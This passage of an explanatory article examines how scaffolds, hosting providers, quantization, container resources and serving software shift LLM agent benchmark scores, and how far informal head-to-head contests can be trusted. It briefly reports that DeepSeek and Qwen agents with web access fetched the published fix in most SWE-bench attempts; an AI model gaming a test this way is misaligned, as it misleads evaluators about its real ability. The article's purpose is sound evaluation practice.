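Using several benchmarks helps if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, but a company that only wants code repaired has no reason to pay for the web-browsing tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over the nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

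### How much does a change of scaffold matter?

The largest published effects come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which is based on 21,730 runs of nine models (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) draws on HAL's results for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for coding, and 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46 percent in SWE-Agent and 12 percent in the general-purpose scaffold.

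A score gap between scaffolds may depend more on how well someone connected each one to the benchmark than on the scaffolds themselves. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. They also point out that most published comparisons run each combination only once, which makes it impossible to separate the scaffold's effect from run-to-run noise.

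Liu and Han therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is the command line. They blocked the internet because, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71 percent of their attempts. For five of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved in each run.

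| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Hy4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

In the first runs of Hy4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 percentage points. In the second runs, each of the three scaffolds solved 24 tasks. Across the seven models, changing the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did repeating a run. No scaffold was best overall. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models differed by only 0.2 points.

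Some combinations did differ by more than chance would explain, and which scaffold did better depended on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points in two runs of the 45 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds. Many of Qwen's replies reached the maximum length, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue a reply that was cut off.

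A scaffold may change which model comes first even if it makes little difference on average, so another large comparison can seem to contradict Hardy and colleagues. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the source of their other 13 benchmarks, reports that the range of average scores between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. But its statistical model gives each scaffold the same effect on every model, so it can't detect a scaffold that helps DeepSeek and hurts Qwen.

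Weak models may depend more on the scaffold than strong ones. Epoch AI makes this claim about agent benchmarks generally, and reports that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds, only partly supports the claim. Models with lower average scores varied more between scaffolds on one of its measures (rank correlation −0.73), but not when only fully correct results counted (+0.16).

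Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing a single setting in tau-bench's own scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points. The test had only 15 tasks, so the change came to four of them, and chance alone could account for about two.

### What the agent knows and how long it has

The instructions can matter more than the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on scientific tasks that required finding and running a specialist program. One task was to estimate galaxies' redshifts, which indicate their distance, from images. The study used three open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, and varied the information, the time limit, the use of written reasoning and the instructions for checking the answer. This gave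 432 combinations for each of four tasks, and more than 18,000 trajectories in total.

The information given to the agent had a larger effect than the time limit or the size of the model. The lowest level included only the task, and higher levels added which program to use, then how to run it, and finally the whole procedure. This result isn't surprising, since a full procedure removes much of the difficulty, but it means a vendor could gain an advantage by writing better instructions for its own model than for a rival's. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

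Some behaviour also depends more on the tools than on the wording of the prompt. Asking the agents to check their answers hardly changed how they checked them, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each?

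Even a scaffold that all the models share may favour some of them. In mini-SWE-agent, an attempt ends when its history outgrows the context window, which hurts models that write at length. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history automatically and add tools for searching and editing files, which help most if the developer trained the model with similar tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models with extra training in one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

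Letting each model use its best scaffold avoids this unfairness but inflates scores, as does publishing only the best of several versions entered on a leaderboard. If a model performs equally well in three scaffolds, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the three scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average. *Harness-Bench* deals with this by choosing the scaffold on one group of tasks and measuring the gain on another. It puts tasks with the same grading template in the same group, so that the measured gain can't come from a scaffold suiting a template that was used to choose it.

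Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the strongest models can do. Testing with leading products also suits an office that must not underestimate a dangerous ability. For most other purposes, running every model in the same two or three scaffolds and publishing all the results is better than either approach. Readers can then compare models within each scaffold, find each model's best result, and see whether the ranking changes between scaffolds.

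### One model, many hosts

Because anyone can host an open-weight model, customers who request the same one by name may get different hardware, software and settings. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined 29 hosts in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3/R1 models. The hosts' list prices were often close to the developer's, but the hosts differed more in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were equally good.

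A host's limit on context length can ruin an agent's score even if the host doesn't otherwise change the model's answers. According to *NariQ* (2026), a task in the coding benchmark DeepSWE takes an agent about 150 tool calls on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. If a host accepted only 64,000 tokens, the scaffold would have to drop part of the history or end the attempt in most of these tasks.

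Epoch AI tested answers by running several open-weight models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Results differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because of heavy traffic, and others returned empty or shortened replies. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss-120B from the company that forwarded the requests, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Problems were more common with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the older Qwen3. Hosts are most likely to run a model badly just after its release, which is when people most want to know how good it is.

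Part of the difference Epoch AI found comes from how it counted errors. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. That is reasonable for someone choosing a host, but a tester who wants to measure the model would repeat the request until it worked, as Epoch AI says it normally does for its own leaderboard.

The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one most hosts offer.

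The software that runs the model adds smaller differences. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) compares several of these programs on the same model and benchmark, and scores typically differed by about 2.7 percentage points. The difference rose to 3.3 points when the software also chose tokens at random, and to 4.4 with each program's default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on school math problems in the program Ollama than in the reference software. Yet the models kept their order in 19 of 20 comparisons, because most of their scores were far apart. Neither paper's figures come from agents, whose errors can build up over many steps.

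### Missing tool calls

Before each step, the host's software uses a chat template to arrange the conversation and earlier tool results in the layout the model learned in training. The model writes its tool calls as text, so a parser then has to find them in the reply. A fault in either the template or the parser can make a capable agent score poorly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a failure. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2 and sent the model about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on the same test, with no formatting errors. vLLM produced 218.

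The engineer found three faults. In the most serious, vLLM discarded a setting it didn't recognise, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template copied into the prompt as stray code. Finally, the parser accepted only labels in the form `functions.search:2` and discarded calls that the model had labelled `search:2`.

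After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. About 300 others still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce. The service also corrects the labels of earlier calls before passing them to the model. Part of Kimi K2's apparent skill with tools therefore came from software that people who downloaded the weights didn't get.

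Moonshot publishes a test that hosts and customers can use to look for these problems. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The company released a broader version of the test with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong settings caused many of the complaints about low scores, but that tests of various hosts also found widespread differences from the official service.

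The newer version has six parts. It checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests reading text in images, understanding other images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and code repair. The long answers are meant to expose faults in memory handling and low precision that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot hasn't published the code-repair part, which is the closest to an agent's real work. Moonshot also sells the service it uses as the standard, so it benefits when other hosts look worse. Customers can, however, run the published parts themselves.

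### Lower precision

Many hosts quantize the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Models usually come with 16 bits per parameter, so the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes. At 4 bits, they need about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary graphics card. The rounding slightly changes the model's token probabilities, so an agent may take different actions.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits usually has little effect on agents' final scores. *NariQ* cites NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, which stayed within 1.6 points of the 16-bit original on Terminal-Bench and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks. With fewer bits, the results can be much worse. Another low-precision version solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, although such versions still do well on short tests. *NariQ*'s own method matched the original within the noise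 at 2.5 and 3 bits but not at 2, so the rounding method matters as well as the number of bits.

An agent can become less reliable while its final score barely changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Google's Gemma-4-31B on the telecom tasks in tau2-bench, with 456 conversations for each version. The 16-bit version scored 66.7 percent and the 4-bit version scored 65.4 percent, but the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5 percent to 38.3 percent.

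The score hardly moved because the benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, and the agent usually recovered before then. When Jang and colleagues rescored the runs, counting as successes only those with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. A company whose systems lock an account after a few failed requests would notice that difference.

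Of the ten combinations of model and task area tested, only this one showed damage on that scale. Qwen-3.6-27B called a tool that wasn't available in less than 0.5% of its calls at either precision. Lower precision mostly increased the frequency of mistakes the model already made at 16 bits, so a tester can look for warning signs in the full-precision trajectories.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in coding. Two 4-bit quantization methods had little effect on final accuracy, but Mistral's Devstral tried to run its code in 42 percent of tasks at full precision and in only 27 percent with one method and 21 percent with the other. An agent that tests its work less often may do worse on harder problems.

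Evidence on 8-bit versions is mixed. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models did no worse with the developer's own 8-bit files, and two scored slightly higher, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored lower in 8-bit. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B. The six it classed as 8-bit or "Turbo" averaged 9 points lower on a mathematics contest than the other 13. The paper gives the widest gap on that contest as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its figures need checking. The services may also have differed in ways other than precision.

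### The computer that the agent works on

An agent needs a machine to work on, in addition to the one that runs the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much this second machine affects scores. The company ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. The strictest level stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the most generous had no limit.

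Agents scored 6 points higher with the most generous resources than with the strictest limits. Part of the difference came from technical failures, which fell from 5.8 percent of attempts to 0.5 percent. Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level reduced these failures but did not clearly raise the score, because most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could now solve tasks in ways that had been impossible with fewer resources.

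In one task, some models begin by installing many data-analysis packages. Under a strict memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematical code themselves and need far less memory. The limit can therefore determine which model does better, even if two testers follow the same written instructions.

How much the software and hosting affect a score depends on the kind of work. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models, so the size of the effect on open-weight agents is unknown.

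### Comparing agents at equal cost

A scaffold can also raise a score at a higher cost, for example by sending the model longer histories or letting it try again. The Open Agent Leaderboard therefore publishes a success rate and a cost for each combination of model and scaffold. The table shows the top five combinations when the leaderboard was announced, with results averaged over six benchmarks. The last column divides the cost by the success rate.

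| Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

All five combinations use older closed models, but the method works for any agent. With the same model, the best scaffold solved 11 percentage points more tasks than the cheapest and cost more than twice as much. The leaderboard's analysis still concluded that the choice of model explained most of the results. It also found that selecting relevant tools before the agent starts ("shortlisting" in the table) improved every model tested.

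A tester can compare agents at equal cost by giving each the same budget instead of the same number of attempts. One attempt with the top agent costs $8.54, which would pay for 12 attempts with the Gemini agent. If the user can recognise a correct result, the Gemini agent does better when at least one of its 12 attempts succeeds on more than 73 percent of tasks. If it keeps failing on the same tasks, the extra attempts don't help. If an employee spends ten minutes checking an attempt, that time will cost more than the tokens.

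Comparing agents at a single budget can also mislead, because an agent that does better at $1 may do worse at $10. A curve of success against spending shows such reversals, and also shows when an agent wastes money on tasks it won't solve. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, failed runs cost 20 to 54 percent more than successful ones.

Costs are harder to determine for open-weight models because hosts charge different prices. Gao and colleagues list prices for gpt-oss-120B from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens. Testers who use their own machines pay for hardware and electricity instead. Liu and Han recorded new input, repeated input (for which hosts often charge less) and output separately, and multiplied each by the developer's list price. Anyone can redo that calculation with another host's prices. For some models, the most expensive of Liu and Han's three scaffolds cost less than 10 percent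 more than the cheapest, while for another model it cost three to four times as much.

### What a fair report states

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives a general rule that testers must keep the other parts of the setup the same, match them, or measure them and correct for their effects before attributing a difference in scores to the model. Readers can check whether testers did this only if the report describes the setup. The table shows the details needed, using an invented test of one open-weight agent.

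| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen 3.8 27B, with the exact revision of the download page and a checksum of the files |
| Host | The tester's own server, two 80-gigabyte processors, 1–3 December 2026 |
| Precision | 4 bits per weight, with the name of the method and a copy of the file |
| Serving software | Version of vLLM, chat template, tool-call parser and interface |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, context of 128,000 tokens, replies of up to 32,000 |
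| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, full instructions attached, no internet access |
| Working environment | 4 processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory guaranteed, container stopped at 24 |
| Limits and runs | 250 steps and two hours per task, five runs of each task |
| Technical failures | 31 attempts failed and were run again; 2 failed again and count as missing |
| Cost | New input, repeated input and output tokens per task, with prices and their date |

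The revision of the download page matters because it covers more than the weights. When Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's chat template, the weights stayed the same, but agents built on the new download could call tools that agents built on the old one had missed. The scaffold's version also matters. Liu and Han note that popular scaffolds are updated more than twice a day, so "Claude Code" without a version number could mean any of hundreds of releases.

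The report should also include the number of technical failures and how the tester counted them. In Anthropic's strictest setup, counting those attempts as failures instead of leaving them out could change the score by several points. The report should include the reasoning effort setting as well, since more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of Kapoor and Stroebl's comparisons.

### Running the same test again

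With an open-weight model, another tester can download the files named in the report, verify them by checksum, and repeat the test years later. She can also change one thing at a time. If a host's version scores 8 points below the published result, she can run the weights on her own server at 16 bits, then at 4 bits, then with the host's chat template, until the gap appears. The engineer who repaired Kimi K2's tool calls could find the faults because he could see the template, the text that went into the model and the raw text that came out. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished reply, and the developer can change or withdraw the model.

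A repeated test won't reproduce every trajectory, because of run-to-run noise, but the scores should agree within the expected range. Repeating a test also requires hardware, and most outsiders don't have enough to run the largest models. They have to rent these models from a host, so they can't confirm which weights the host uses. Epoch AI notes that methods exist for detecting low precision or faulty hosting, but that they need a correctly configured local copy for comparison.

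## How far can an informal head-to-head test be trusted?

Many people choose an agent without running a benchmark. They give two agents a few tasks of their own, with no fixed protocol, and keep the one whose work they like better. This is an informal test, which users often call a vibe test. Some testers publish posts and videos announcing that one model has beaten another.

### Why people test models themselves

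Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about informal model testing. Of these, 82 percent had done it, and 86 percent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from sites such as X and Reddit, nearly all had technical backgrounds, and 92 percent used AI tools every day. People who answer a call for a survey about testing models probably test them more than most, so the figures don't describe ordinary users.

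Respondents most often complained that benchmarks don't measure how well a model fits their workflow and style. But when they judged a model's output themselves, 92 percent considered correctness, 59 percent clarity, and 41 percent fit with their workflow. Their own tests therefore mostly measure correctness, as benchmarks do, but on tasks they care about more.

A model can seem worse than its scores suggest for several reasons. It may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, the user's hosting provider may run it badly, or the user may have had bad luck in three attempts. Some users also expect a cheap model to be worse and notice its mistakes more. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the 86 percent doesn't show that benchmarks are wrong that often.

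Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They sorted these with help from two language models, which they had chosen through an informal test of their own. They found that testers personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer. For example, a reviewer for the technology site Tom's Guide wanted an idea explained through cooking to people with no technical knowledge, and praised clear, familiar language. A software engineer could put the same question to the same models and prefer the drier answer.

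### The same models with different users

To measure how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short programming problems from each of two standard sets and described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem to suit each user. Two models answered every version once, and a panel of language models compared their answers from the intended user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise the panel judged qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the user cared about each.

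The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from the same company, and how often Alibaba's Qwen3-32B beat the smaller Qwen3-14B. The neutral versions reword a problem without adding anything about the user.

| Imaginary user | GPT-5.1 wins: original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts | Qwen3-32B wins: original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
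| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% | 54% | 54% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% | 53% | 62% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% | 38% | 54% |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 91 percent of the comparisons for the advanced developer and 3 percent for the beginner. The prompts were the same for both, so the difference comes from the criteria. Personalising the prompts as well raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3 to 77 percent, while neutral rewording barely changed it.

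This is probably because GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while gpt-oss-20b explains at length, like a tutor. The judges marked GPT-5.1 down for its brevity when they imagined a beginner reading, but the original prompts contained no mention of a beginner. The first result therefore reflected GPT-5.1's default style more than its ability to explain. Someone who gives two agents bare instructions may likewise reject one for leaving out something it would have included if asked.

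The evidence is weakest for the personalised prompts, which produced the most striking shifts. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts and was also one of three judges, along with gpt-oss-20b, in a match it competed in. Results were mostly similar when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts, which makes it less likely that the shifts depend on GPT-5.1's rewriting. Six graduate students also checked a sample of judgements on two other pairs of models. They agreed with the judges 89 percent of the time on the original prompts, but the sample included only eight comparisons with personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low. Part of the shift may come from the judges' own preferences.

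The experiment also didn't test the models as agents, since each gave a single reply without tools. People who use agents also care whether the agent asks before deleting a file, how long it takes and how much of its work somebody has to redo, so personal taste can influence their choice in more ways. On the other hand, long tasks produce more outright failures, and a repair that doesn't work loses regardless of its style. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

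### The Word Gem contest

In spring 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 won a contest at the Word Gem Puzzle. The board is a grid of letter tiles, between 10 by 10 and 30 by 30, with one blank space. Players slide tiles into the blank to form English words. Each model wrote a program that connected to a game server and played the other models' programs, so the models didn't choose the moves themselves.

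*Kimi K2.6 Just Beat the Frontier Labs at Their Own Game* ranks GPT-5.5 third, Claude Opus 4.7 fifth and Gemini Pro 3.1 sixth among the ten entrants. NameOcean's *When Open-Source Outsmarts the Closed Garden* (2026) calls Kimi's win decisive. It gives 20 points to Xiaomi's MiMo, which came second, 16 to GPT-5.5, 12 to Claude and 9 to Gemini. The version of MiMo that played wasn't open-weight.

The result depends on ten programs, however many matches they played. Repeated matches can be misleading, as another word game shows. In Robot Word Racer, programs search a grid of letters for words. AI Productivity's *AI Coding Test* reports three rounds, all played by the same programs, so the scores look more consistent than they might if the models had written new programs each time. Claude Opus 4.6's program scored 258, 324 and 272, and Gemini's scored 0 in every round.

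Margins can mislead too. A word in that game scored its number of letters minus six, so a three-letter word lost three points. ChatGPT's program finished on −74,383, about the score for claiming 25,000 three-letter words. A single misunderstanding of the scoring rule, repeated automatically, could explain the whole deficit.

### How surprising was the win?

If all ten models were equally good at writing such programs and luck decided each contest, each model would have a one-in-ten chance of winning each contest. Word Gem was the 12th of 13 contests held up to that point, according to a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A model that entered all 13 would have a 75 percent chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.9¹³). Kimi K2.6 had entered only the last five, so its chance would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

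The claim in the headlines was easier to meet, because Kimi only had to finish ahead of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. If the four models were equally good, Kimi would beat the other three in a quarter of contests, and would do so at least once in five contests 76 percent of the time. A win by any other open-weight entrant would have produced much the same headline, so the chance of such a result was even higher.

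A forum user called yorwba made a similar objection. The organiser had run each model once on each problem and then highlighted the 12th problem, which yorwba compared to tossing two coins once each to find out which is biased. That comparison is slightly too harsh, because a single contest does give weak evidence that the winner is better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared GLM-5.3 with its smaller version, a single run of each favoured the larger model about 72 percent of the time.

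The series as a whole is better evidence. Its overall table counted medals and so favoured models that had entered from the start, including Claude, which had dominated the early contests. Another commenter looked only at the five contests that Kimi had entered and found that Kimi came first. Kimi and Claude each failed to finish one of them, and ChatGPT failed to finish two. But this comparison still rests on at most five programs from each model.

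Other critics doubted that the game measures programming at all. One Hacker News commenter argued that it rewards whichever model happens to find the best strategy for a word game, and that a fair comparison would need 100 or more varied puzzles.

Another comment on Hacker News pointed out that Kimi had won with a naive strategy. Some rivals never moved a tile, and others claimed words that lost them points, so a program that did nothing would have beaten them. The commenter suspected a fault in the contest, because these models can solve much harder problems. The models may also have misread the rules. If so, the results partly reflect how well they understood the scoring, which is a useful skill but not the coding ability that the headlines were about.

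The contest also had strengths. The game's rules determined the score, and the organiser put code in a public repository, where readers could examine the programs. Because Kimi K2.6 has open weights, anyone with the hardware could also test the model itself by giving it the same instructions 20 more times and entering all 20 programs.

Larger tests partly support the result. In coding tests by gertlabs, a ranking built on hundreds of test environments, Kimi K2.6 was level with MiMo V2.5 Pro as the best open-weight model and did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 was well ahead. Artificial Analysis also ranked Kimi first among open-weight models on its combined index of ten tests, with 54 points, but behind GPT-5.5 (60 points), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results support the contest's finding that Kimi was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, but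 contradict its ranking of Kimi against the closed models, which was the part that made the news.

### When the rules decide the result

A later contest, apparently from the same series, shows how much a result can depend on details that a headline leaves out. *Different models solve number-theory race problem*, posted by yogthos, describes the seventeenth challenge, which used palindromic primes. These are prime numbers that read the same in both directions, such as 131. The server gave a position in the list of these primes, and each program had to find the prime at that position, write it in binary and report the length of the longest run of consecutive ones. For 131, which is 10000011 in binary, the answer is 2. There were ten rounds, and faster correct answers earned more points.

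| Model | Points | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | 24 | 9 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 20 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | did not play | – |
| Grok Expert 4.20 | did not play | – |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | produced no program | – |

Kimi K2.6, the Word Gem winner, came sixth here. It gave the fewest correct answers of the seven programs that played, but it was the only one to answer the last and largest case, which it did in 43 milliseconds. That answer earned 10 of its 18 points. Nemotron gave twice as many correct answers as Kimi but got only 5 points because it was slow. If the organiser had ranked the programs by number of correct answers, Kimi would have finished last and Muse Spark would have tied for first.

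GPT-5.5 and Grok scored nothing, although both had written correct programs. The instructions allowed programs to do some of the work before the first round, so both programs spent about 100 seconds calculating the complete list of primes before connecting to the server. The server accepted registrations for only ten seconds, a limit that appeared in its code but not in the instructions. Both programs missed the deadline, which is why Nemotron finished ahead of GPT-5.5.

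MiMo failed in a different way. In each of three attempts, it wrote about 65,500 tokens of reasoning and reached the length limit before producing any code. This was its fourth contest in a row without producing a program, so it was probably not bad luck. But a higher limit might have changed the outcome, and users who can set the limit themselves may never have the problem.

Readers know all this only because the unusually thorough write-up explains each failure and quotes the relevant code, although the full match log isn't public. A post with only the final ranking would have looked just as authoritative.

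### Drawing a pelican

In another well-known informal test, which is much simpler, Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, then publishes the result. Anyone can see at a glance whether the bicycle has a proper frame and whether the bird is sitting on it.

Willison himself has doubts about what the drawings measure. Developers could also train their models for this famous prompt, and one Hacker News commenter mentions suspicions that they already do. Castillo checked 1,008 images for signs of such training and found none. Even without such training, a pelican drawing is only one reply to one prompt and has little to do with how a model behaves over hundreds of tool calls.

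### A small test that can separate two agents

A few precautions that don't require a laboratory can make an informal test far more informative. One blogger who compared Claude with Vibe, a coding agent from Mistral, ran the agents repeatedly, which shows how much each one varies. A programmer choosing between two agents could do the following.

1. Collect ten tasks from recent work before trying either agent, and include some dull ones. Finished tasks are the easiest to judge, provided that the agents can't find the solution in the project's history or online.
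2. Write down what counts as a better result. For a repair, this might be that the program works, then that nothing unrelated has changed, then that a colleague can review the change in ten minutes. Decide in advance what counts as a tie.
3. Run each agent three times on every task, with the same instructions and budget and a fresh copy of the files. Give the task to the agent whose three results are better overall. The three runs still count as one task.
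4. Ask someone else to label the results A and B in random order, and to remove any comments or file names that identify the agent.
5. Report every task, including ties, crashes and tasks that turned out to be unfair. Say how many other agents and prompts were tried.

Setting the criteria before the test matters because testers' judgments can change. One Hacker News commenter who compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes picked a winner and then changed their mind after more thought. A tester without written criteria can easily resolve such doubts in favour of the agent they already prefer.

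A tester can judge finished files without knowing which agent produced them, but hiding an agent's identity doesn't work while she is using it, because a regular user will soon recognise its manner. She can still record the time, the cost and the number of times she had to step in, which her preferences are less likely to distort than her general impression.

The fresh copy in step 3 prevents a less obvious kind of unfairness. A user who turns to a second agent only when the first is stuck will nearly always give the second one a better start. In the same discussion, a user described a web program whose buttons did nothing. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 couldn't find the cause after several rounds, even when the user gave it an error message about a missing file. The user then moved to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which started the program, requested the missing file itself and found the faulty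 setting in about 20 minutes. The user didn't credit the model, because the two scaffolds differ. Codex also had the error message from the outset, while Claude received it after several failed attempts, which were still in its history.

Once the tester has a winner for each task, a calculation called the sign test shows whether luck could explain the split. If the agents are equally good, each task is like the toss of a coin. With ties left out and *n* tasks remaining, the chance that one agent or the other wins at least *k* of them is

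*p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ*

for any *k* above half of *n*, where *C(n, k)* again counts the ways to choose *k* tasks from *n*. For a split of 9 to 1, *p* is 2 × (10 + 1)/1,024, or 2.1 percent, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level. For 8 to 2, it is 2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 10.9 percent, which isn't. The table gives the narrowest significant split for tests of different sizes.

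| Tasks with a winner | Narrowest significant split | Chance of a split at least this wide between equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none (even 5–0 is not enough) | 6.3% for 5–0 |
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.1% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% |
| 30 | 21–9 | 4.3% |

Most informal comparisons use fewer than six tasks, which is too few for this test to find a significant difference even if one agent wins them all. A split of 8 to 2 doesn't show that the agents are equal. An agent that would win 70 percent of such tasks in the long run gets the nine or more wins out of ten needed for significance only about 15 percent of the time. The programmer has to choose one agent, so she may reasonably choose the one that won eight, but she shouldn't tell her readers that it is better.

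The last step in the protocol matters because each extra comparison is another chance for an agent to win by luck. If a tester compares a new agent with five equally good agents, and the comparisons are independent, at least one will show a split of 9 to 1 or wider about 10 percent of the time. A reader who sees only that comparison will think the chance was 2 percent.

A company can collect a larger sample from work it has to do anyway. A Hacker News commenter suggested giving every ticket (a bug report or request from a user) to each model and counting how many results the company accepts. Another objected that even one model's results would vary across twenty attempts at the same ticket. A third replied that the basketball player Steph Curry has bad days too, but nobody would doubt he was better than an amateur after each had taken 100 shots. The gap between two good agents may be much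 smaller than the gap between a professional and an amateur, so the company could need several hundred tickets to find out which agent is ahead.

### What a few tasks can establish

One success is enough to show that something is possible. The Word Gem contest proved that an open-weight model could write a program that beat those from the leading closed models at a new game. Kimi's sixth place in the later contest doesn't change that. The tester only has to check that the agent did the work itself and didn't copy a solution.

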